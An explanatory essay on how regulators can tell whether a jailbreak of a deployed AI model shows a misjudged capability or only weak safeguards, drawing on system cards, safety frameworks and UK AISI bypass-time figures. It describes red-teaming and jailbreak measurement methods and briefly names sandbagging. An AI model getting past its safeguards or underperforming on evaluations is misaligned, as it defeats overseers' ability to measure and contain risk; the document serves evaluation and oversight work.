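# Regulator re-tests of AI models: does a successful jailbreak prove a misjudged capability or only weak safeguards?

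## Refusals, capability and what a regulator can re-test

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and some report the results to public authorities. In a re-test, an authority runs its own tests on a released model to check the company's findings. Its testers may try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer meant to block.

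Suppose a developer has told a regulator that its new model cannot give a beginner serious help towards a biological weapon, and that the chatbot refuses such requests anyway. Some months after release, the regulator's testers open ordinary accounts, get past the refusals and receive what looks like a dangerous answer. The refusals were certainly weaker than the developer believed. Whether the model is also more capable than the developer believed depends on what the answer contains and how much a beginner could do with it, since a fluent, technical answer can still be useless in a laboratory.

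The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and does not regulate AI companies, published a close parallel, *Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2026. It describes covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. All four produced feasible attack plans, each in under 12 hours. Their safeguards denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO's testers got round them with common techniques. GAO noted that the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise take.

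The defences failed on all four platforms, but it is much less clear whether any of the four companies had misjudged its model. GAO's plans concerned conventional attacks. Developers' capability tests typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber operations and autonomous AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. A company could have measured all of those capabilities correctly and still have failed GAO's test.

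### The model and the deployed system

The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns input text into output text. The deployed system is the model as users encounter it, with refusal training, filters, monitoring and account rules in place. In its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

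The same model can behave quite differently in two systems. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.1 model on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt (text that the product adds to every conversation) improved how the model handled harmful requests. A tester who uses the same model elsewhere, without those instructions, may get worse results.

Refusal training is the first safeguard and the only one that alters the network. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further to decline certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) attributes the weakness of this method to its emphasis on when to refuse rather than on what makes an output unsafe. A model trained this way handles openly malicious requests well but can fail when a user hides the purpose. The paper's alternative, safe-completion training, rewards the safety of the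 answer itself. When a biology question has both good and bad uses, the model can then explain the general idea and leave out the detail that would make it actionable.

The next safeguard is filtering what goes into the model and what comes out. Many of these filters are classifiers, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. When a request to the Fable 5 chatbot triggers one of the new classifiers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set these classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. At launch, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

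Monitoring works across conversations and often after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest class of models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring makes a re-test harder to interpret. If a tester extracts one dangerous answer and then loses the account, the refusals and filters have failed, but the monitoring may have worked as designed. Whether that counts as success depends on how much harm one answer can do.

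Access rules determine who may use which version of a model. A developer can reserve a less restricted version for vetted users, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it released one set of weights under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which lets users run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can remove it by further training.

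Developers stack these layers on purpose. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth. If a safeguard at the training, deployment or monitoring stage fails, the others limit the damage.

### Why a refusal is weak evidence of inability

Filters, monitoring and access rules don't change a model's weights, so they can't remove a capability. Refusal training does change the weights, but it mostly leaves the dangerous knowledge in place and makes the model less likely to share it.

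Bowen and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark that tests weapons-related knowledge in wording mild enough that models almost never refuse. They then had a language model rewrite the questions as open requests that a malicious user might make, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 complied with only 10 to 15% of the open requests but scored 70 to 75% on the multiple-choice questions. Ignorance of chemistry is therefore a poor explanation for its refusals. However, picking the right option is much easier than writing a procedure that works, so the score measures knowledge more than practical skill.

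Their second experiment is more direct. They trained Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights are public, to stop refusing. Refusals fell sharply while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions held steady, so the knowledge was already in the network. The Frontier Model Forum tells its members that standard safety-trained models "mask capabilities" that people with few resources could reach through jailbreaks or basic further training.

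Some researchers try to delete the knowledge itself. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) counts a lower score on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP as a sign of successful removal, then trains the model again and checks whether the "supposedly erased" knowledge resurfaces. The second check implies that a low score after erasure does not by itself prove the knowledge is gone.

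### How testers measure capability

A model's capability is what it can do when it is properly prompted, has the tools it needs and does not refuse. A model that can write working attack code when given a terminal and clear instructions has that capability, even if the public chatbot refuses the same request.

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. UK AISI found that raising the cap on the computing power AI agents may use in a test changes their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A tester who sets the cap low and records a failure has under-elicited the model, meaning that the score is below what the model can achieve. Counting refusals as wrong answers has the same effect. The Frontier Model Forum lists this and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model,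 among the things to rule out before trusting a low score.

No test tries everything, so developers need a standard for when to stop. The Forum's standard is realistic effort, meaning that testers should match what the relevant attackers could achieve with their resources. It also advises leaving some room for progress, because better prompts and tools developed in the months after launch may unlock abilities that nobody could elicit before. A regulator who re-tests a model half a year later has those better tools, so a higher score can mean that the developer tested badly or only that elicitation methods have improved.

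To keep refusals out of the measurement, developers use a helpful-only model, a version with refusals trained out or never trained in. Bowen and colleagues explain that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case they have to build the helpful-only version specially. Anthropic tested both the fully trained and helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 5 on running harmful influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so that result doesn't show whether it could have done them. The helpful-only version attempted them and performed well below the level needed for an autonomous operation, so its result supports a claim about capability.

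How dangerous a capable model is depends on its uplift, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. Both results can be right, because the first study assessed written protocols and the second assessed laboratory work. A jailbroken answer is also a written document, so it does not by itself show a regulator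 that the model would help someone carry out the laboratory work.

Developers use capability thresholds to turn such measurements into decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an evaluation organisation's comparison of company policies, describes these as levels of capability that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. One threshold in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. Words such as "significantly" and "basic" leave a lot to judgement, so two competent teams could place the same model on different sides of the threshold.

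### Two findings and the duties behind them

A re-test can produce a bypass finding, which shows that testers can get past the deployed safeguards, or a capability finding, which shows that the model can do more than its developer concluded.

Some jailbreaks are more significant findings than others. Some work for a single request and need fresh effort for the next. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, so the user can work with the model in that area much as if it had no safeguards. Even a universal jailbreak is evidence about the safeguards rather than the model's capability, because it gives access to whatever the model can do, which may be a lot or a little.

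Bowen and colleagues set out four combinations of capability and refusal strength. A model without dangerous capabilities and with weak refusals may still be safe to deploy, though the developer will need better safeguards before releasing a stronger model. A model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals may be safe behind a controlled interface but is unsafe to publish as open weights. The developer should not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities and weak refusals until it has improved the safeguards. A model without dangerous capabilities and with strong refusals poses the least risk.

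In their data, the verdict on GPT-4o depends heavily on the threshold. GPT-4o complied with about half of the 39 dangerous chemistry requests and, like o1, scored 70 to 75% on the multiple-choice questions. If a score of 60% is already too high, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any deployment. If scores up to 80% are acceptable, its compliance rate is only a warning about future models. The authors present these numbers as an illustration, not a safety assessment, and the models date from 2024.

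A regulator also needs to know what the developer had concluded beforehand, which this grid leaves out. If a company had openly reported that its model was dangerous and relied on filters, testers who get a dangerous answer past those filters have made a bypass finding but not a capability finding, however alarming the answer, because the company had judged the model's capability correctly. If the company had reported that the model fell below the threshold, the same answer might amount to both.

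A capability finding calls into question how well the model was evaluated, and a bypass finding calls into question the measures meant to contain its risks. Evaluating the model and reducing its risks are two broad duties, but they can overlap, because a proper evaluation may also have to cover the safeguards. A jailbreak that any competent tester would have found can therefore reveal poor testing as well as weak safeguards.

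The findings also require different kinds of access. Anyone with an account can look for a bypass, but measuring capability cleanly usually requires a helpful-only model, which only the developer can supply if the weights are private. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that government agencies and other outside evaluators mainly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they lacked access to anything else. Access has since widened in some places. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI had given UK AISI test models without guardrails, along with prototypes of its safeguards. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* says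 developers "may" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards under these agreements, which suggests that doing so is optional.

With either kind of access, a successful attempt is stronger evidence than a failed one. Bowen and colleagues treat the results of both kinds of test as lower bounds, because nobody can try every jailbreak or be sure of having drawn out a model's full ability. One working jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail, but they may still be weak if a week of testing finds none. Similarly, a low score on a capability test may understate what the model can do, even when the regulator ran the test.

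## What the developer claimed before release

A jailbreak can refute only what the developer claimed, so anyone judging a re-test has to start with the developer's statements. Developers make three kinds of claims about a dangerous capability. The first is that the model lacks the capability and needs no special safeguards. The second is that the model has the capability, or may have it, but safeguards make the risk acceptable. The third is that the model scored low on a test in which it could still refuse. Companies rarely mention that the model could refuse, so a reader usually has to work this out from the description of the test.

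| What the developer claimed | What a bypass refutes | What else a regulator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability, so special safeguards are unnecessary | Nothing by itself, because the claim does not rest on safeguards | Whether the jailbroken answers give real help at the level the developer ruled out |
| The model has or may have the capability, and safeguards make the risk acceptable | The claim about safeguards, if the bypass was easier or broader than the developer allowed for | Whether the answers go beyond the level of capability the developer had accepted |
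| The model scored low, but its refusals were active during the test | The step from a low score to a lack of capability, if the model now answers what it refused in the test | How a helpful-only model scores on the same test |

Exact wording matters most for claims about safeguards. One successful jailbreak disproves a company's claim that its safeguards are impossible to bypass. If the company claimed only that a bypass would take weeks of expert effort, the jailbreak disproves that claim only if testers succeeded much faster. To judge that, the regulator needs a record of how long the work took.

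### Where to find the claims

Most claims about a particular model appear in its system card, where the developer describes its tests and conclusions at release. There may also be a more precise internal version. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report and omits details that could help attackers. OpenAI's leadership relied on the internal report when it judged the safeguards sufficient for launch, so a regulator with the power to demand documents should ask for it.

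The developer's claims may also appear in its safety framework, a standing policy that sets capability thresholds and explains what the company will do when a model reaches them. Companies revise these frameworks, and a revision can change which claim a jailbreak refutes. Under its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after mitigation, and allowed deployment only if the post-mitigation score was "medium" or below. An easy jailbreak therefore cast doubt on the score that had permitted the release.

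OpenAI replaced that arrangement in April 2025. Version 2, described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, has two capability levels: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open up new ones. The company rates a model's capability, then decides separately whether the safeguards are sufficient, so a jailbreak counts against the decision about safeguards but does not change the capability rating. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology requires security controls and, before public release, safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research) requires only security controls.

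OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title refers to an incident that exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI controlled its models during training and testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has separate parts for capabilities and safeguards and uses the High and Critical levels. If a new framework replaces version 2, a regulator should judge older claims by the version that applied when OpenAI made them.

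Anthropic has moved further from its original design. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the mitigations each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. GovAI cautiously approved of the later rewrite because it considered honesty about constraints better than commitments a company will not follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect from 8 July, centres on Risk Reports and sets rules for their contents, redactions and external review. Notes on the old AI Safety Levels are now in an appendix. Since April, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request external reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. For Anthropic's models, then, a regulator should read the Risk Report and any outside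 review alongside the system card.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a finding about the capabilities of either model would apply to both. But a bypass of Fable 5's filters would provide little evidence about the safeguards on Mythos 5.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly separates capability from safeguards. In the September 2025 version, evaluations test whether a model is reaching a "critical capability level", and a separate review assesses whether mitigations have reduced the risk enough for release.

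### Several claims in one system card

The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, has enough detail to tell the three kinds of claim apart. OpenAI makes a claim of the second kind about cybersecurity. It rates Astra as Critical, meaning that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and standard research tools, and supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it had adapted the attack to the official release.

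If a regulator jailbreaks Astra and obtains a serious exploit, that confirms what OpenAI published about the model's capability, so any criticism has to be about the safeguards. OpenAI promised only a limited amount there. It concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and says it aims to make them require "considerable time and effort" from an attacker. Before release, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and added mitigations for them. Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This account is consistent with a regulator's experts finding a bypass after two months, but not with their finding a broad one in an afternoon.

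In the card, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and relies on safeguards to contain that risk. It also concludes that Astra is below Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four current tests for Critical. On one, which involved predicting how well certain bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells, the public version scored 0.42 and a helpful-only version 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75.

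A jailbroken answer that helps a beginner with a known pathogen would therefore be consistent with what OpenAI said about Astra's capability, but one that helps an expert design a new pathogen could contradict it. The regulator has to compare the answer with the right threshold, and "dangerous biological help" is too vague for that. OpenAI also argues that a single response getting past one layer of safeguards is less worrying at the High level, because an attacker would probably need tailored troubleshooting over many steps. One alarming answer may therefore not disprove even the claim about safeguards.

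A simpler claim of the first kind concerns AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated Astra below High, citing among other results a test on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI says is below its threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High two months later, while the related model GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below it. A jailbreak is a poor way to challenge the claim about Sol, since models normally debug code on request. A regulator could test the claim better by giving Sol more time and better tools.

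One of the biology tests nearly produced the third kind of claim. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and used the expert baseline of 80% as the threshold. Astra scored 63.33%, which seemed comfortably below it. But Astra had declined to answer many questions fully, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%. Had OpenAI published only the first score and concluded that Astra was below the threshold, a later jailbreak could have shown otherwise. Counting every refusal as correct probably overstates what the model knows, and OpenAI calls the result a conservative upper bound.

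Other companies have not always published enough for readers to make this check. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it used such versions where relevant, without specifying which tests. For Google DeepMind, the comparison lists tools, repeated attempts and prompting but no helpful-only version. The institute found no mention of any of these methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A company may do more than it publishes, so a regulator has reason to ask how an undocumented test was run before treating a low score as a claim about capability.

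### Safeguards as a precaution

Developers sometimes add safeguards without knowing whether a model has crossed the capability threshold that requires them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used for earlier models. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer confidently rule that out.

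This makes a later charge of misjudgment much harder to prove. If a regulator had jailbroken Opus 4 that autumn and shown that it gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, Anthropic could have replied that it had allowed for that possibility. A claim that Anthropic thought the model was harmless would have been false. The regulator could still have argued that the safeguards were inadequate, or shown that the model had reached a higher capability level that Anthropic had ruled out.

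The same result for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, would have been far more damaging. Anthropic had concluded that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for biological weapons and did not need the stronger safeguards. A jailbreak that drew equally dangerous answers from both models could therefore have shown only that Opus 4's safeguards could be bypassed, but it might have shown that Anthropic had misjudged Sonnet 4's capabilities.

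OpenAI has taken precautionary positions too. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI said it was strengthening safeguards and expanding tests. It rated ChatGPT Agent, released the next month, as High. The company went further in December. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on an exercise in breaking into computer systems had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI responded by planning "as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines High as the ability to develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or to meaningfully assist complex and stealthy intrusions.

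Planning for a capability is a weaker claim than concluding that a particular model has it, so a regulator should check when each statement was made. OpenAI first announced that Astra might reach a cyber rating of Critical. Its position changed within weeks. *Path to Astra* records that by 1 September 2026, after more tests, OpenAI believed the model did reach Critical. The card followed two days later. Quoting only the first statement would make OpenAI look less certain at release than it was.

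Precaution makes it harder to hold a developer to account, because a company that says every model "may" have a capability can hardly be wrong about it. In return, the company has to build and defend the safeguards and accept more refusals of legitimate work. Astra's High rating in biology is also partly precautionary. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful, and it says that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. If those studies showed that Astra gave novices little help, OpenAI would have overestimated the risk, and no regulator would treat that like underestimating it.

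### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if companies always published two sets of test results, one from before mitigation, on a model that does not refuse, and one from after it, on the version released to users. In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues proposed that companies report both. They wanted disclosure to approved government bodies to be mandatory. Because full results could help attackers, they suggested that companies tell the public at least which thresholds a model had crossed.

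Besides GPT-4o and o1, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered about 55% of the multiple-choice chemistry questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered about 45% correctly. Claude, Gemini and o1 each complied with 10 to 15% of the dangerous open requests. Under the illustrative 60% limit, the developers of Claude and Gemini could argue that their models lacked the capability. OpenAI could not argue this for o1 and would have to rely on the model's refusals. Neither argument would work for GPT-4o, which complied far more often.

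The compliance rates reflect how the models responded to the questions as asked, so they do not measure resistance to a determined attacker. Bowen and colleagues recommend separate robustness tests to measure that.

A survey of company practice found that developers rarely published test results from both before and after mitigation. OpenAI's system card for o1 was the best example, with detailed comparisons on weapons-related tasks. Google had reported only tests after mitigation for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models, but had not defined how often it refused or published matching results with safeguards on. Meta had published only one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, saying that it had found no meaningful uplift, and had not made clear which version it tested.

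One objection to the proposal is that a developer needs only one good argument. If the model cannot do the dangerous thing, nobody needs to know how well it refuses, and if it refuses reliably, its underlying ability matters less. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal rates on a harmless model still help predict whether the same methods will protect a stronger one, and that knowing the underlying ability helps people prepare for when the refusals fail. A regulator has a further reason to want results from both before and after mitigation. A successful jailbreak weakens the company's argument from refusals, and only the result before mitigation shows how much danger the refusals were containing. Testing a helpful-only model creates a security risk because the model is itself worth stealing, but Bowen and colleagues think restricted access can manage this.

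Part of the idea has since been put into practice. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice asked developers to include this comparison in their Model Reports. OpenAI let SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, test two versions of Astra, one helpful-only and one with safeguards. The version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse.

### Whether the results support the claim

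Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with biological threats. Yet o3 matched or beat experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was reaching its limit. OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area, and published six multiple-choice results without comparing them to human performance. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

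A commenter on the post defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that a model can beat experts on a benchmark and still be much less useful than an expert in practice, because benchmarks do not require long-term memory or continued learning. This is a reasonable argument for high thresholds, but a company that relies on it should say so. Otherwise, a regulator who gets an expert-level answer out of the model cannot tell whether the company missed the ability or knew about it and thought it fell short of the threshold.

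By this standard the Astra card is an improvement. For each High-level biology test, OpenAI gives the threshold, the human performance it comes from, and the score with and without the adjustment for refusals. The card is weaker on the tests for Critical, because OpenAI calls their thresholds difficult to set and bases several on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If a model scored just above one of those thresholds in a regulator's re-test, the dispute could easily shift to whether the threshold was set correctly.

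Stein-Perlman also complained that companies under-elicited their models. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which Stein-Perlman took as a sign of weaker elicitation that Anthropic should have explained. When Google DeepMind recalculated one of its results to allow the model several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

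Meta's case is the most useful for judging a re-test. When outside researchers repeated some of its cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's evidence no longer ruled out dangerous capabilities, although Stein-Perlman adds that the model did not have them. A regulator who reproduced that increase would have shown that Meta tested badly, but would have needed a harder test to show that Meta's conclusion was wrong.

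## Measuring how easily the deployed safeguards can be bypassed

Few developers still claim that nobody can get past their safeguards. OpenAI promised only to make universal jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra laborious. Anthropic has argued that perfect resistance is impossible for now, so it tries to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to produce, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). A regulator can't test these claims about effort and scope by reporting only that its testers got through.

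### What to record besides success

The usual measure of effort is how many hours a skilled tester needs to find a working jailbreak. This figure depends heavily on the tester, so a regulator should also record what the testers knew about the safeguards, which tools they had and whether they started from a published attack.

More attempts alone can raise the measured bypass rate. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares fixed attacks with an attacker who adapts to the model's replies, using a sample of 100 harmful behaviours. Fixed attacks got past a layered defence on 11 of them, and the adaptive attacker on 48. An attacker who made repeated attempts without seeing any replies succeeded on 41, so most of the difference came from having more attempts. A developer could publish the 11% in good faith, while a regulator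 whose testers made more attempts and adapted to the replies could get 48% from the same safeguards.

The share of requests unblocked also depends on what counts as success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the success rate was 100% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, a method that can count incoherent text as a success. Manual inspection put the rate at about 42% of 50 requests, counting a request if at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose that the developer grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards), so that the grade reflects any loss of quality the jailbreak causes.

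A model's output is partly random, so the same jailbreak can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that two models can give identical refusals but pose very different risks, because one may have been far closer to giving a harmful answer. It proposes measuring this with a curve that shows, for each amount of attacker effort, the highest probability of a harmful answer from any prompt the attacker has found so far.

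A jailbreak's breadth is the range of requests it works on, from a single request to all of them, in which case it is called universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds a second measure, depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, through a whole conversation or over a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth matters most for harms that take many steps.

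Monitoring is harder to include in the test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers when the system would have banned them, and adding a time penalty for each of these would-be bans. A separate team would work out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

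Many tests cover only part of the deployed system. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, by Xin, Chen and colleagues, criticises earlier studies for attacking models without the filters that normally surround them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says current evaluations also leave out defences such as access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends reporting results separately for each major deployment.

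A system that refused everything would do well on all these measures, so the regulator also needs to know how often the deployed system refuses harmless requests. In the layered-defence experiments, attack success fell by 11.7 percentage points for each extra point of false refusals with one simple defence, but by only 2.9 points with the layered one. The layered defence still had the lowest attack success overall. A developer who uses a weaker defence may be trying to keep the product useful, and a regulator should expect to hear that argument.

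### Minutes for some systems, hours for others

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is the fullest public record of how much effort it takes to bypass safeguards. UK AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. By the time of the report, they had found one for every system they tested, and the jailbroken systems gave prohibited information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

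UK AISI measured how long an expert needed to bypass the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. On the earlier system, the expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

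The comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse, so the fortyfold increase isn't an industry average. It also doesn't measure danger directly. UK AISI cautions that a model can comply with a request and still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave more figures from the same team and called time-to-jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Open-weight models took much less time than closed ones. With differences this large, a regulator who jailbreaks a chatbot for one kind of request learns little about how well it resists others.

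UK AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, although they might be expected to recognise a user's intent more readily. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies describes a slight upward trend that is tiny beside the fortyfold difference, and attributes the large gains to companies' investment in defences. For a regulator, the weak correlation means that an easy jailbreak is poor evidence of either high or low capability.

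The results from 2026 are mixed. CNAS reports that in January testers found no universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they did find narrower ones. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also describes the team getting hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. For Fable 5, UK AISI found a jailbreak for single replies within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it evidently considered this one narrower.

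The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026 does not show that safeguards had stopped improving, because the later test concerned hacking, where defences have tended to be weaker than in biology, and UK AISI had developed a stronger attack method in February. Davies had already observed that attackers become more sophisticated whenever defenders make progress. The 1,700 hours are not directly comparable with either figure, because they add up the work of many testers, some of whom may have been much less skilled than UK AISI's. A regulator comparing its own result with the developer's should compare the testers first.

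### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Is seven hours a lot? That depends on what an attacker gains by spending them. Clymer and colleagues, whose authors include UK AISI researchers, built an "uplift model" to answer this for novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one way to connect safeguard tests to decisions about release. The model needs three groups of inputs:

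- Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from each success (D), how long attackers are prepared to persist, and their chance of success after a given time without AI.
- The same experts use capability tests to estimate the chance of success with a helpful-only model, and how many harmful requests a novice would make to it per day (Q).
- Safeguard tests supply E(r), the total time an attacker needs to get r harmful requests past the safeguards.

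The expected damage per year is then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how many attackers would spend that long. In words, the formula averages the chance of success over all attackers and multiplies it by the number of attempts and the damage from each success. The developer calculates this once for a world without the AI system and once for a world with the safeguarded system. The difference is the model's output, the extra expected damage per year that the system causes.

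The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. An attacker who makes r requests needs r/Q days with an unprotected model, and r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards to reach the same chance of success. In an example with invented numbers, a project that needs 100 requests at five a day takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If each request needs its own jailbreak and these add 60 days, the project takes 80 days, and many attackers would give up. If one universal jailbreak covers all 100 requests and adds seven hours, the project still takes just over 20 days.

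On that reading, even the better of UK AISI's two systems would barely delay an expert attacker, as long as the jailbreak kept working and the account wasn't banned. The delay would be longer for a novice, who would first have to find the jailbreak or get it from someone else. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the average novice, so that any error overstates the risk.

Capability and safeguards are separate inputs to this calculation. If the helpful-only model hardly improves a novice's chances, the extra risk is close to zero however short the bypass time is. If it improves them a great deal, the same bypass time may be unacceptable. A regulator who measures a shorter bypass time than the developer did has corrected E(r) but has not yet tested the developer's estimate of what the model can do.

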